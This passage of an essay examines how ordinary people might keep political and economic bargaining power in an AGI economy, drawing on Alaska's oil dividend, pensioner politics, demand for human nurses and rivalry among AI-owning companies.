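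Restrepo suggests treating compute, like land, as a public resource. Alaska does something similar with oil and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022 because the state was short of money, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the cut. The residents legally owned the fund through the state, but politicians decided each year how much to pay them. A dividend from compute would be safer if the constitution fixed the payment and citizens could still punish a government that tried to change it.

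Retired people show that a group can have political power without working. They can't strike, yet politicians in rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions. In the 2024 US election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. Andrea Campbell (2003) argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* that Social Security, the American public pension, helped make older people politically active by giving them an income, free time and a benefit to defend. An AI dividend might likewise make millions of voters determined to keep it.

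But pensioners have support that people in an AGI economy might lack. Younger voters expect to grow old themselves, and without pensions they would have to support their parents. Pensioners also paid into the system for decades, so cutting their pensions looks like breaking a promise. Above all, other people's work still pays for the government. Greece repeatedly cut pensions after 2010, when it ran out of money and its creditors demanded savings. If nobody worked, people would need a tax on AI that raised enough money, and a government unable or unwilling to exempt the companies that paid it.

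Workers could also keep some bargaining power if customers insist on people. Suppose the worker in the first example is a nurse whose patients refuse care from a machine. Her employer has no substitute, so her pay returns to 70. But people who lose other jobs will also want to become nurses. If competition for other jobs reduces her outside option from 40 to 10, she earns 55, and if the employer can easily replace her with another nurse, she earns still less. Customers' preference for people would protect most people only if there were many such jobs and customers could afford to pay for them.

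The owners of AI may also disagree with each other and look for allies. Suppose two groups of companies control 48 and 47 percent of a country's power, in some rough sense, and ordinary people control the other 5 percent. Each group needs the people's support to form a majority, unless the two groups join forces. If the groups control 60 and 35 percent, the larger one can ignore everyone else. People therefore gain from close competition, as women did when politicians fought over narrow majorities. They would also need something to offer, such as votes or land, and a way to punish an ally who broke a promise after winning.
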